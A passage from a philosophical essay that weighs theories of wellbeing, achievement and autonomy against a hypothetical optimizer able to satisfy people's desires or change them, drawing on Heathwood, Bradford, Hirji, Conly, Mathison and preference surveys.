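Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, defends a version of the desire theory that gives up that theory's advantage over hedonism. He arrives at it through a well-known objection. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train who has a disease believed to be fatal. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to recover, and the stranger does, but Parfit never sees him again or learns of the recovery. The simple desire theory implies that the recovery made Parfit's own life go better, which is hard to believe.

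Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life, which would still include the woman's desire to build a boat. Heathwood thinks that desires about other things can matter too, so he proposes counting a satisfied desire only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. He then defines a person as well off to the extent that she believes she is getting what she wants, with each belief counting in proportion to the strength of the desire. He also argues that pleasure consists in this "subjective satisfaction" of desire. If he is right, the best version of hedonism and the best version of the desire theory are the same theory.

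On this theory, the false memories give the woman everything that could benefit her, because she wants to have built a boat and believes that she has. Heathwood also accepts that it is good for people to look forward to getting what they want. An optimizer could therefore benefit the woman considerably by letting her believe for years that she would build a boat one day, while never giving her the timber.

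The case of the stranger on the train does not support a theory this permissive. It suggests that an event has to reach a person somehow to benefit her, but requiring her to know that she got what she wanted would satisfy that condition. A woman with false memories of building a boat doesn't know that she built one, because she didn't. Heathwood needs a further argument that mere belief is enough. His account of pleasure seems to provide one only for people who already think that wellbeing consists in pleasure. Anyone who rejects hedonism because Crisp's Q has done none of the things she remembers has the same reason to reject this version of the desire theory. The rest of this section assumes that it matters whether people actually get what they want.

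### What the gift is worth

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, describes a simple view in which a person's wellbeing is the total strength of her satisfied desires minus the total strength of her frustrated ones. Only desires for things wanted for their own sake count, and the person must still want the thing while she has it.

Suppose the woman has three such desires: for the boat to exist (strength 4), to sail it (5), and to build it (6). The overnight boat satisfies the first two, for a total of 9 out of 15. Suppose that if the optimizer leaves her to build the boat, she succeeds with probability p and satisfies all three desires, and otherwise has no boat and satisfies none. Her expected total is then 15p, which is greater than 9 if p is greater than 0.6. The optimizer could also remove her desire to build the boat and then deliver it, which would satisfy 9 out of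 9.

| Measure | Gift | She builds | Desire removed, then gift | Building beats the gift if | Building beats removal if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total satisfied | 9 | 15p | 9 | p > 0.6 | p > 0.6 |
| Share satisfied | 60% | p | 100% | p > 0.6 | never |
| Satisfied minus frustrated | 3 | 30p − 15 | 9 | p > 0.6 | p > 0.8 |

The three measures give the same answer about when building beats the gift, because her desires add up to 15 in both cases, but they differ on removing the desire. If only total satisfaction counts, removal gains nothing over the gift alone. If the share of desire satisfied counts, removal gives a perfect score, which building can match only when success is certain. Heathwood's simple theory subtracts frustrations, so removal raises the value of the gift from 3 to 9, and building is then better only if she is more than 80% likely to succeed.

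The numbers are invented, and small changes in the story move the thresholds. If the woman wants the boat to exist only so that she can sail it, that desire should not count. The gift then satisfies 5 out of 11, and building beats it when p is above about 0.45. Heathwood thinks that finding a task arduous necessarily involves having some desires frustrated. If the hard evenings take away 3 points whether or not she succeeds, the threshold for p rises to 0.7. Difficulty then counts against building the boat, although on Bradford's account it is part of what makes building it an achievement.

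The example also assumes that the woman gets nothing if she fails, but an optimizer could easily let her try and deliver a boat only if she failed. Her expected total would then be 15p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + 6p, which is more than the gift provides if she has any chance of success. On the measure that subtracts frustrations, this policy also beats removing her desire if p is above 0.5. She would have to wait two winters to go sailing, which is a disadvantage. But an optimizer that didn't change people's desires would often have good reason to let them try things for themselves.

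### An optimizer that changes what people want

Removing the desire to build looks like cheating, and a desire theorist needs to explain what is wrong with it. This is harder if, as Heathwood requires, a person must still want the thing while she has it. He introduces this requirement to deal with ordinary changes of taste. Suppose a man has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but a week beforehand he comes to prefer easy listening. Playing him rock and roll would not benefit him, however long he had wanted it. This seems right, but the requirement also implies that if a woman has wanted to build a boat for ten years and an optimizer removes that desire overnight, her ten years of wanting it count for nothing.

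She might also have wanted to go on caring about boats. Heathwood admits that it is unclear how his requirement applies to present desires about the future. If such desires count, the change frustrates this one, but an optimizer could remove it the same night.

Adding desires also causes problems. In Parfit's Addiction case, someone injects a person with a drug that every morning gives him an extremely strong desire for another injection. He has a guaranteed supply for life, and the injections are neither pleasant nor painful. If wellbeing is a sum over desires, the drug makes his life better, which Parfit found hard to believe.

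An optimizer can sometimes raise all three measures by changing the person instead of her circumstances. Suppose it gives the woman the overnight boat and also a new desire, of strength 20, to drink from a blue cup every morning, and then supplies the cup. The total satisfied rises from 9 to 29, the balance of satisfaction over frustration from 3 to 23, and the share satisfied from 60% to 83%. The share also ranks a person who satisfies her only desire, a faint one, above a person who satisfies 14 out of 15.

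Heathwood sets Addiction aside in his 2005 paper but defends the satisfaction of artificial desires. His example is a man who watches late-night infomercials and comes to want a Flowbee, a vacuum cleaner attachment that cuts hair. Heathwood points out that people often stop wanting such things once they have them, and so gain nothing from them. A purchase can also cost so much that it frustrates other desires. If some people say the man does not really want a Flowbee, Heathwood thinks this can only mean that the desire conflicts with many of his others. But if the Flowbee arrives, the man stays glad to have it and he gives up nothing important for it, then he is better off, and the origin of his desire makes no difference in itself.

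This is reasonable to say about advertising, because an advertiser wants a sale and has little control over the rest of the viewer's mind. An optimizer might be able to make a new desire last, supply its object for free and remove any old desires that conflicted with it. The more thoroughly it did this, the fewer grounds Heathwood would have for calling the new desire defective, so his defence of actual desires is weakest against a highly skilled manipulator.

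Heathwood could reply that desires for easy things tend to be poor ones to have. He compares himself, happy with Muzak and mashed potatoes, to a twin who loves Mozart and fine cooking. The twin may be better off because Muzak soon gets boring and because people want Mozart more intensely once they have learned to appreciate him. Similarly, the woman who loses her desire to build loses the chance to satisfy it. But this objection concerns only how much desire satisfaction she gets. An optimizer could replace the lost desire with another of strength 6 for something it can supply, and on Heathwood's theory she would then have lost nothing.

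Many desire theorists appeal instead to what a person would want if she were fully informed. Heathwood doubts that this helps in general. A fully informed person could still have strange desires, and someone who would want caviar if she knew more about it may gain nothing from caviar now. It is also unclear whether we should imagine the woman fully informed before or after the optimizer changes her. Before the change, she would presumably still want to build her boat, but afterward she might learn exactly what the optimizer did and not want to undo it.

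### Adaptive preferences

An optimizer might change what people want by changing their options, without directly altering their minds. Philosophers and economists call a preference adaptive if a person has it because she has adjusted to the options available to her. The usual example is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to criticize measures of wellbeing based on how contented people are, because people who have lived in severe poverty may have learned to want very little.

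Suppose the woman finds that whenever she mentions a boat, a bookcase, or a new roof for the shed, one appears overnight. After a few years she stops planning to build things. Nobody has deceived or drugged her, and she is getting everything she wants.

Her case resembles those that concerned Sen, but the contented poor are hungry or ill, so we can see that they are badly off without knowing what they want. The woman is healthy and well fed, and lacks only occasions to do things for herself. To call this a deprivation she has got used to, we have to assume that doing things for herself would be good for her even though she no longer wants to. Desire theorists deny this, so her adaptation can't show that they are wrong. It does show that they need to consider more than present contentment, because she might have had more satisfaction over her life as a whole if she had kept her earlier desires.

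### Is the loss a loss of wellbeing?

Heathwood can agree that the woman whose desires have changed is missing something, because he distinguishes how well off a person is from how virtuous, dignified or accomplished her life is. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man whose only wish is to count blades of grass in parks. Heathwood thinks that this man's life lacks excellence and is worse for it, but that the man himself is not worse off, and that stopping him would probably harm him. He thinks such lives make us uneasy because we want ourselves and the people we love to achieve worthwhile things as well as to be well off.

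This protects the desire theory as a theory of wellbeing, but it does little to support handing the world to an optimizer. If people reasonably care about achievement as well as wellbeing, a system that maximizes only wellbeing has too narrow a goal. The original objection could be restated with "a good life" in place of "wellbeing", and Heathwood's distinction would support it. Heathwood is also not committed to the simple theory, which he says is probably false because of remote desires like the one about the stranger on the train.

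### Wanting a certain kind of life

Parfit answered Addiction differently, suggesting that a desire theorist could count only "global" desires, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Few people want a life of daily injections, however strongly they would want each injection when the time came. On this view, the woman's wish for a particular boat hardly matters, but a wish to lead the life of someone who makes things would matter a great deal.

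Plant, in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that this is the same theory that underlies much research on happiness, on which wellbeing consists in a person's judgement of how her life is going overall. He thinks people can make that judgement only by comparing the life they have with the life they want. He illustrates the theory's appeal with an artist who is miserable because of poverty and repeated rejections, but who judges that his life is better than it would be if he gave up and became an accountant. It seems odd to insist that the artist is wrong. On this theory, an optimizer that made him a contented accountant would presumably harm him unless it also changed his view of how he should live.

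Plant himself rejects the theory. His main reason is that if a person's own judgement settles how well her life is going, she can have a perfect life just by deciding that she has one. He calls this automaximisation, and reports that he has made this decision about his own life as an easy precaution in case the theory is true. He adds that governments that accepted the theory could encourage people to rate their lives more highly instead of trying to make them healthier or richer. An optimizer could presumably do this on a much larger scale.

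The philosopher L. W. Sumner requires a person's judgement of how her life is going to be informed and autonomous, so it doesn't count if it depends on ignorance or manipulation. Plant replies that someone could freely decide, knowing all the facts, that her life is going perfectly. Sumner's requirement does allow this, but it excludes judgements that an optimizer has implanted.

But this requirement is a problem for skeptics about autonomy, because it applies to everyone, including people who do not mind being manipulated. A skeptic who thinks that autonomy matters only to those who want it can't easily accept a theory that counts people's satisfaction only if they came to it autonomously. She would also have to say what counts as manipulation. It would be hard to say, for example, whether an optimizer manipulates people if it talks them out of their ambitions using only true statements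 but argues far better than they can.

### Good because she enjoys it

A recent theory falls between hedonism and the desire theory. In *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) proposes that when a person's attitude to something makes it good for her, this is because she is disposed to take pleasure in it. Both the pleasure and the thing are good for her. The proposal resembles the reply Dietz offered to hedonists, and both imply that false memories of building the boat would leave out something good for the woman. Pallies denies, however, that the proposal is a form of hedonism.

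Pallies disagrees with many desire theorists about desires that involve no pleasure. He describes Eva, who walks to work through a park because her parents always told her it was better than walking through the city. She values these walks and believes they are good for her, but she has never enjoyed them or felt glad to have taken them. Pallies thinks she would lose nothing if she gradually stopped valuing them. If he is right, a man who works hard only because his family taught him to prize hard work may lose little when an optimizer does the work, unless achievement is good regardless of how he feels about it, a possibility Pallies leaves open.

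He also separates how good it is to get what one wants from how bad it is not to get it, which the boat calculation combined. He imagines three violinists who play at a party, too absorbed to notice whether anybody is listening. A newcomer would be thrilled to have an audience but doesn't expect one. A diva takes an audience for granted and would hate to be ignored. The third violinist cares only about being paid. The newcomer and the diva would both prefer the guests to listen. Pallies argues that an attentive audience is very good for the newcomer and an inattentive one is very bad for the diva, and that in each case it makes little difference to the other two.

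The measure that subtracts frustrations is based on the assumption that if building the boat would add 6 to the woman's wellbeing, not building it must subtract 6. Suppose she is like the newcomer, and would love to have built a boat but would not be upset if she never did. Then there is nothing to subtract, so the gift is worth 9 instead of 3 and removing her desire gains nothing. An optimizer has more reason to remove her desire if she would be bitter about not having built the boat. Even then, on Pallies's view, removing her motivation would not be enough to cancel the loss. Building a boat would still be good for her as long as she would enjoy it, so the optimizer would have to change what she is able to enjoy.

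### What people want besides happiness

For a desire theorist, how much an optimizer cannot deliver depends partly on what people want. If people wanted control over their lives only because it made them happy, an optimizer could satisfy them by making them happy in some other way.

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether people choose the option they expect to bring them the most happiness or life satisfaction. Respondents read about pairs of options and said which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied. One pair was a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours. The two answers usually agreed, but the differences were systematic. The sense of purpose and control over their lives that people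 expected from each option helped explain their choices even after accounting for expected happiness, as did family happiness and social status.

These results suggest that people want purpose and control for more than the good feelings they bring, as a desire theorist who takes achievement and autonomy seriously would hope. The choices were hypothetical, but in other experiments people were willing to pay real money to keep control of a decision. The list also included social status, which people evidently want beyond the happiness they expect from it. Few philosophers would conclude that status is good in itself, so the results call for some caution.

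In a second survey by some of the same economists, about 4,600 Americans chose between bundles of different goods. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) found that respondents gave high weight to happiness and life satisfaction, and also to family, health, security, values and freedoms.

In the most detailed study of this kind, *What Do People Want?* (2025), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues asked people to rate 126 aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, and then to choose between small changes in pairs of them. A respondent might choose between raising her financial security by four points and her physical health by five. From more than 574,000 choices by 896 people, they estimated how much people valued an extra point on each aspect, relative to the average aspect. Parents valued a point of "your children's health" at about 67 times the average. A point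 of life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average, and aspects related to status ranked near the bottom.

Two of the aspects were "your sense of purpose" and "your sense of control over your life". Benjamin and colleagues listed the ten aspects that people valued most in a presentation of the results, and neither is among them. All ten concern family or other loved ones. In a chart from the same presentation, a group of 15 aspects labelled meaning and fulfilment comes about halfway up, above work and status but below relationships and feelings. The abstract of a revised version describes meaning as important but puts family, money and health first. These results give some support to the view that self-authored goods are overrated, because an optimizer could do a great deal for people's health and finances.

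The survey may be weaker support than it looks, partly because its wording does not always separate having something from bringing it about oneself. The ninth most valued aspect was "your ability to protect your loved ones". Some respondents may have wanted their families to be safe, which an optimizer could arrange, and others may have wanted to be the ones who kept them safe. The respondents also came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and were more likely than other Americans to be under 50 and to have a college degree. People might exaggerate how much they care about their children and play down how much they care about status, but Benjamin and colleagues estimated that such biases explained only about 15% of the variation between aspects.

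People in other countries may have different priorities. *People almost universally value having good character, happiness, health, meaning, and relationships* (Lomas, Felton and colleagues, 2026) ranked money below meaning, using data from 22 countries. What people say they value in general may also differ from the trade-offs they would make to get a little more of something.

The 2025 survey's most serious limitation is that it measured how much people wanted a little more of each thing, given how much they already had. For many aspects, the people who rated their current level lowest valued an improvement most. An American adult who already makes most of her own decisions may reasonably prefer better health for her child to slightly more control over her own life. If an optimizer kept her child healthy and made most of her decisions for her, she might well want the control more.

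## Could achievement and autonomy be good in themselves and still be overrated?

A is the value to the woman of having built her boat, apart from the boat itself and the satisfaction. A skeptic can accept that A is greater than zero and still think an optimizer could easily make up for its loss. This milder skeptic doesn't need a theory that explains achievement and autonomy away, but does need some idea of what makes them good and how much they count against health, comfort and pleasure.

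### What difficulty adds

On the simplest account, which Bradford calls the Simple Product View, an achievement is worth whatever it produces. If finding a cure is good only because of the cure, nobody loses anything when an optimizer supplies the cure overnight.

Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, explains that Bradford rejects the Simple Product View because of climbs like Everest. On that view, anyone who climbs the mountain when she could have taken a helicopter has wasted her effort. A defender could say that the climb itself is the product. Bradford replies that the defender must then say what is good about the climb, and that any likely answer, such as the courage or strength it displays, appeals to difficulty again. But someone might value courage for itself and care about difficulty only because easy climbs don't require courage.

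To isolate difficulty, Bradford compares two novelists whose books are equally good. Smith has the usual mixture of frustrating and enjoyable days. Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health and finds the writing agonizing. Bradford thinks that Jones has clearly achieved more, and that only the extra difficulty can explain why. She gives the perfectionist explanation that effort exercises the will. According to Hirji, she adds that an achievement combines will and reason in a single process, and that this kind of unity is worth more than its parts would be separately.

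On this account, effort largely determines what Bradford calls the essential value of an achievement, the value it has simply as an achievement. A schoolchild who solves an easy equation may achieve as much as a mathematician who finds a new proof, if they try equally hard. A valuable product can make an achievement better, but it doesn't add to this essential value.

The comparison of Smith and Jones helps defenders of achievement less than it seems to. If Jones's only misfortune had been a leaking roof that made every page harder to write, his achievement would still have had more essential value than Smith's, but few people would conclude that the leak had done him any good overall. If they are right, extra difficulty of this sort adds very little to a life, since even a minor nuisance outweighs the benefit. Bradford can accept this, because she says difficulty is not the most important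 value. But accepting it makes it harder to argue that people would lose much if an optimizer made their lives easier.

### Bradford's critics

Hirji thinks Bradford's account goes wrong by concentrating on the will. She adapts an example from Virginia Woolf about two equally talented siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to London, where he writes some of the most enduring works in English. Judith has chores and a husband she did not want, and manages to write only a few middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If Judith had to struggle harder than William, Bradford's account gives her achievement the greater essential value. It also implies that her achievement would have had less of this value if she had shared her brother's advantages and written much better poetry.

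Bradford can reply that William's work is more valuable in other ways, for example because it has delighted generations of readers, and that it was impressive for Judith to write anything at all. Hirji accepts that this was impressive but argues that the two struggled with different things. William's difficulties were part of writing, but most of Judith's came from having to find the time and confidence to write. Judith's circumstances let her show determination but denied her the chance to become the poet she could have been.

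Hirji's second case is a violinist who plays a Paganini caprice effortlessly after months of practice. Bradford says the performance is no achievement for him because it isn't difficult, though it would be one for most violinists. She could add that his years of training were an achievement. Hirji answers that if the violinist had finished the training and then injured his wrist before the concert, he would have achieved less. The violinist would also be proud of the ease itself, because it shows how far he has developed his skill.

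She therefore drops the requirement of difficulty and defines an achievement as a competent process that ends in a product and "tests the limit" of one of a person's capacities. These capacities plausibly include creativity, practical and theoretical reason, physical ability and the will. Testing one often takes great effort, but sometimes a person does it by acting with ease, and sometimes the product has to be good enough for the capacity to be tested.

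The violinist is a convincing counterexample, and Hirji's account also leaves much more room for an optimizer to help. An optimizer that ended poverty, illness and housework would remove the obstacles that held Judith back. On Bradford's account, the same help would reduce the essential value of whatever people went on to do. Hirji also compares Taylor, a gifted songwriter, with Katy, who has little talent, and holds that if both write the best songs they can, they achieve equally much as songwriters. So on her account, people would achieve no less if an optimizer could do everything better than they can.

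Hirji's account is less clear about skills that are given to someone. If the woman woke up with a master boatbuilder's abilities and used them to the full, she would seem to meet Hirji's condition, even though she built the boat easily. But Hirji says the violinist's ease is valuable because it reflects how far he has developed his skill, and the woman would not have developed hers. If meeting the condition is all that matters, an optimizer could give someone a good part of an achievement by giving them the ability.

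McNaughton and Rawling (2001) set a higher standard in *Achievement, welfare and consequentialism*. They hold that an activity is an achievement only if it is worthwhile, which depends on both its outcome and how it is performed. On that view an optimizer could do more damage to achievement, since it could make the outcomes of many activities pointless, though not their grace or style.

None of this shows how much an achievement adds to the life of the person who achieves it. Hirji explicitly treats that as a separate question. Bradford says that achievement is among the things that make lives go well, including the lives of subsistence farmers and stay-at-home parents, but she doesn't say how much pleasure or health is worth giving up for it.

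### Finishing things

Even people who think it is good to do things for themselves may overvalue getting them done. Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, calls an activity "telic" if it aims at a point at which it will be over, such as walking home or proving a theorem. An "atelic" activity, such as going for walks or spending time with friends, has no such point, so people can stop doing it but can't complete it. Building a boat is telic, and so, it seems, is every achievement on Bradford's account, because each is a process that ends in a product.

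Setiya imagines a scientist who believes that discoveries are worth making for their own sake, and who makes plenty of them. In the middle of her life, she begins to feel that it is all just one project after another. Setiya thinks she has noticed a real defect in how she lives. Her projects give her life purpose, but she engages with each one by trying to finish it, and once it is finished it can no longer guide her. He compares this to a person who would "make friends for the sake of saying goodbye". Immortality wouldn't help, because she would only have more projects of the same kind. He advises her to solve problems in order to be doing science, rather than doing science in order to solve problems.

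This describes a certain mood well, but it is weaker as an argument that finishing things has little value. Once the boat is in the water, the woman can no longer spend her evenings building it. But she still built it, and defenders of achievement think that having built it is what is good for her. Setiya allows that finishing a project may be good in itself, and says that his argument does not directly settle how much it counts. He objects to letting projects dominate a life. He goes further only "with some anxiety and much self-doubt", when he suggests that in an ideal life people could treat their projects purely as means.

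If atelic activities matter most, an optimizer poses less of a threat. It can't go for a walk on anyone's behalf, and a walk with no destination has no result that the optimizer could bring about first. By building a boat overnight, the optimizer defeats the woman's plan to build the boat she needs, but it doesn't affect her evenings with her friends.

But the two kinds of activity are not easy to separate. MIT News quotes Setiya listing parenting among activities without an end point, while Bradford counts raising a family as an achievement, and both descriptions fit the same years of work. Setiya also admits that nobody can simply do philosophy; they have to do something specific, such as read a book or write a paper. If an optimizer had answered all the questions worth asking, it would be harder to see the point of working on them.

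Defenders of achievement can find some support on this point in his remark about music. He says the value of composing music depends on the value of listening to it, since there would be no reason to write music that nobody had reason to hear. But it doesn't follow that composing would add nothing to the life of someone who could always listen instead. Even if an optimizer supplied endless excellent music, a person might live better by writing some.

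### How much is it worth to choose?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave different kinds of reasons for letting people run their own lives. One is that people usually know their own circumstances and feelings far better than anyone else does, and care more about the result, so they tend to make better choices for themselves. This makes autonomy valuable as a means. The argument is strong against interference by Victorian legislators, but it would be weak against an optimizer that could predict better than a person herself which job or town would suit her.

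Mill also thought that choosing is part of a good life. Mathison's University of Toronto doctoral dissertation, *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (2018), quotes a passage in which Mill imagines a person who lets the world choose his plan of life. Mill grants that others might guide such a person along a good path and keep him out of harm's way, but asks, "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" Because Mill already grants the good results, pointing out that an optimizer would give better guidance doesn't answer him. "Worth as a human being" sounds more like excellence than wellbeing, and Heathwood would say that the two are different. But Mill calls individuality one of the elements of wellbeing in the chapter's title, so he probably had both in mind. He doesn't indicate in this passage how much a badly chosen life of one's own is worth compared with a pleasant life that someone else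 planned.

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz argues that whether people need autonomy to live well depends on the society they live in. Modern societies expect people to choose their work, their homes and whom they marry, and much of what is valuable in these societies depends on their doing so. For example, a marriage between people who chose each other is a different relationship from an arranged one, and the choice is part of what makes it good. So people in these societies can hardly live well without autonomy. But Raz allows that people could live good lives in a society where custom settled their work and their parents arranged their marriages.

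A skeptic can use this to argue that if autonomy is valuable only where social institutions presuppose it, an optimizer could change the institutions over a few generations, and the people born under the new ones might lose little by having few choices. This argument does not apply to people alive during the change, whose careers and marriages already depend on choice. Even if the new society were good, Raz's view gives no reason to prefer it to a society of people who run their own lives.

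The most direct attack comes from Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, who says that autonomy is "not all that valuable". Her argument can be set out as follows:

1. People value autonomy because they believe that they are rational and well suited to running their own lives.
2. Psychologists and behavioral economists have found that people often reason badly about how to reach their own goals, in ways that education and willpower don't correct.
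3. So leaving people to choose for themselves often costs them more than the autonomy is worth.

Conly concludes that governments should ban cigarettes and trans fats, limit debt and make people save more. Most people would stop a friend who was about to drink antifreeze thinking it was a sports drink, and she thinks many ordinary mistakes are similar. When she was writing, about 20% of American adults still smoked despite high prices and decades of warnings, and she thinks most of them probably wished they didn't. She would weigh each measure's benefits against its drawbacks, including the resentment of the people it restricts, rather than look for a fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable interference.

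Conly also disputes Mill's fear that paternalistic laws would make everyone alike. She replies that people conform readily without any laws, so they may need help, such as compulsory education, to think for themselves. She answers the worry that guidance would make people childish by following Aristotle, arguing that people get better at making good decisions by making them, even under guidance.

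Her evidence of bad reasoning seriously weakens the idea that people choose best for themselves. It does much less to weaken Mill's claim that choosing is part of a good life, because that claim doesn't depend on choosing well. In her examples, people also give up very little autonomy for a very large benefit. A ban on cigarettes removes one option among thousands, and people who live longer because of it have more years to make other choices. Even someone who valued autonomy extremely highly could therefore vote for the ban.

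Conly also leaves the most important choices alone. A review of the book, *Against autonomy* (2014), describes her paternalism as "means-only", because it would help people achieve goals they set for themselves. So her argument doesn't show that a whole life of making one's own choices is worth little, which a skeptic would need to show if an optimizer were to choose everything.

A strong reply to Conly is that no government can help people reach their goals without deciding how much each goal matters. A smoker may want to live to 90 and also want a cigarette with her coffee every morning. If the government takes away the cigarette to protect her health, it puts her health first, and she might not. Conly can answer, probably correctly, that most smokers would put their health first. But there is no similar agreement about how much comfort to give up for achievement. The woman who wants to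 build a boat may think that two cold winters in a shed are worth it, and her neighbour may think she is mad. How much her own achievements should count is one of the larger questions a person decides when she runs her own life.

### Bad, or only less good?

Losing something good is different from suffering something bad, but people sometimes describe a life without autonomy as if it were terrible in itself, which would make it hard to compensate for. In Mathison's example, excruciating back pain stops a person on his way to buy ice cream, so he misses the pleasure of the ice cream and also suffers the pain. Mathison asks whether a lack of autonomy is more like the missed pleasure or the pain. If autonomy is good, its value might run from +100 for complete control over one's life down to 0 for none, or from +50 down to −50.

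Mathison tries to settle the question by considering happy people with little autonomy. John's parents force him to become a philosopher, and he is as happy as he would have been if he had chosen it. The Epsilons in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* are mostly content, though they have almost no control over their lives. Truman, in the film *The Truman Show*, is happy in a town he can't leave, where others manipulate him. If these lives seemed bad overall despite their happiness, a lack of autonomy would have to be bad in itself. Mathison thinks the Epsilons and Truman have lives worth living, but he admits that this doesn't settle the question, because their happiness might outweigh the badness of lacking autonomy.

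Other cases don't help much. Drug addicts lack autonomy, but they also have cravings, poor health and money troubles, so it is hard to tell what the lack of autonomy contributes. When Mathison tries to imagine a life without enjoyment, achievement or knowledge, and to vary only the autonomy, he has no clear view. He concludes that a complete lack of autonomy is neutral, mainly because that seems right to him, and says he has no response to someone who thinks it mildly bad.

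He also suggests why it can seem worse than neutral. Indoctrinating people or overriding their decisions is a serious wrong, and we may mistake that wrong for a harm to their wellbeing. This is plausible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* notes that the general agreement about autonomy's importance shows up in the principle that autonomy deserves respect, which concerns how to treat people. If Mathison is right, an optimizer that manipulated everyone could wrong them gravely while making their lives only somewhat less good.

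Achievement is different. Mathison argues that if achievement is good in itself, it has a counterpart that is bad in itself, the worst form of which he calls bungling. He compares bungling to believing something false despite strong evidence against it. If the woman ignored the plans and ruined the timber, she might be worse off than if she had never tried. When the boat appears overnight, she neither achieves nor bungles anything. An optimizer that did everything for people would prevent their worst failures as well as their achievements.

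For many purposes, it doesn't matter where the zero lies on the scale. A fall from +100 to 0 is as large as a fall from +50 to −50, so a person who loses all her autonomy loses the same amount either way. The zero does matter to whether a happy life without autonomy is worth living at all. It also matters if preventing bad things is more urgent than providing good ones, or if the value of one good depends on how much a person has of another.

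### Adding, multiplying and having enough

Suppose life X has happiness 9 and achievement 1, and life Y has happiness 6 and achievement 7. The person living X might have an optimizer that does nearly everything for them, while the person living Y has a harder time and gets more done. To say which life is better, we need a rule for combining the two goods.

The simplest rule is to add happiness and achievement. Let w be the number of points of happiness that one point of achievement is worth. X is then worth 9 + w and Y is worth 6 + 7w, so Y is better only if w is above 0.5. Someone who puts w at 0.4 believes that achievement is good in itself and still prefers X.

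| Rule | Life X | Life Y | Y is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 9 + w | 6 + 7w | w > 0.5 |
| Multiply | 9 | 42 | always |
| Add, but achievement counts only up to 4 | 9 + w | 6 + 4w | w > 1 |
| Add, but achievement counts only up to 2 | 9 + w | 6 + 2w | w > 3 |
| Add, but achievement counts only up to 1 | 9 + w | 6 + w | never |
| Add, using the square root of achievement | 9 + w | 6 + 2.65w | w > 1.8 |

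The reason for adding is that each good seems to be worth something without the others. Mathison borrows the philosopher Thomas Hurka's example of an athlete who plays only for money. If she breaks records, the achievement still seems to count in her favour. Mathison also imagines a doctor who gives him the correct treatment without his consent. Mathison loses the value of having chosen, but he still benefits from getting better.

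If these goods are added together, enough happiness can make up for any loss of achievement or autonomy, which many defenders of self-authored goods dislike. Adding also requires a value for the weight w, which the philosophical accounts of achievement don't supply. An optimizer that used the same w for everybody would be weighing people's goals for them, which is what Conly's critics object to. Objective-list theorists can reply that people may be wrong about w, but an optimizer may be wrong too.

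Multiplying suits people who think that other goods are worth little without self-authored ones. The philosopher Will Kymlicka holds that a person's life goes better only if she leads it "from the inside", according to her own beliefs about value. On his view, making a person pray does nothing for her unless she sees the point of praying. Multiplication has the same effect, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Mathison thinks this is much too strong. Other people often interfere with our choices for our own good, and it is hard to believe that everything we gain from this is worthless to us.

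Multiplying also leads to strange results when one of the scores is negative. An unhappy artist with happiness −2 and achievement 7 would score −14. If her achievement score were only 1, she would score −2, so her greater achievement makes her life much worse. The ranking also depends on where the achievement scale starts. If we add 20 to both achievement scores, X gets 189 and Y gets 162, which reverses their order. Under the simple additive rule, adding 20 to both wouldn't change their order. So anyone who multiplies has to say what counts as having no achievement or no autonomy, and probably has to agree with Mathison that having none is neutral.

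A more moderate rule also makes the goods depend on each other. Suppose a life is worth its happiness plus one tenth of the product of its happiness and its achievement. X is then worth 9.9 and Y is worth 10.2. Y is slightly better, even though on this rule achievement is worth nothing without happiness, while a happy life with no achievement is still worth all of its happiness. Defenders of the hybrid view, on which achievement benefits only people who enjoy or want it, could find such a rule attractive. It is also in the spirit of Bradford's idea that a whole can be worth more than its parts.

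A threshold makes most sense for autonomy. Raz requires adequate options, and a person who can already choose among hundreds of careers gains little from a few more. Liam Shields proposes a similar threshold for justice, which he says requires giving each citizen "enough" powers of deliberation and scope for making decisions. Mills (2017), in *On the Limits of the Principle of Sufficient Autonomy*, argues that this principle would struggle to protect autonomy as well as many liberals expect. Mills is writing about what a society owes its citizens, but a threshold for wellbeing raises a similar worry. If the threshold is low, an optimizer could take away all the autonomy above it and the person would count as no worse off.

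A threshold is harder to defend for achievement. On Bradford's account, the value of an achievement keeps rising with its difficulty, other things being equal, and on Hirji's it keeps rising as a person gets closer to her limits. Diminishing returns are more plausible. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, the people who rated their current level of something lowest often valued an improvement in it most. If we represent diminishing returns with the square root of achievement, w has to be above about 1.8 for Y to be better, so this rule favors the skeptics' view more than simple addition does. But under the same rule, a fall in achievement from 1 to 0 removes as much value as a fall from 4 to 1. Skeptics could then be right that busy, successful people would lose little by achieving less, but wrong to say the same of people who already achieve very little.

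## What happens to people when they lose their jobs or retire?

For many adults, a job is one of the main places where they do difficult things competently, so people who lose their jobs or retire give some idea of how satisfied people can be with less to achieve. Studies of these people measure mood and satisfaction, so the results bear on F (felt satisfaction and other benefits) and not on A. The results still matter because defenders of achievement often say that people without work become miserable. A skeptic who thinks achievement is good only for the satisfaction it brings also needs to know how much it brings.

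### Marienthal

In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian town whose factory had closed. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman there who had lost her job. She said the day she went back to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and not only because of the money: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive."

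Jahoda later argued that a job supplies five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, a recognised status, and regular activity. People who lose their jobs lose all five at once and may not easily find them elsewhere.

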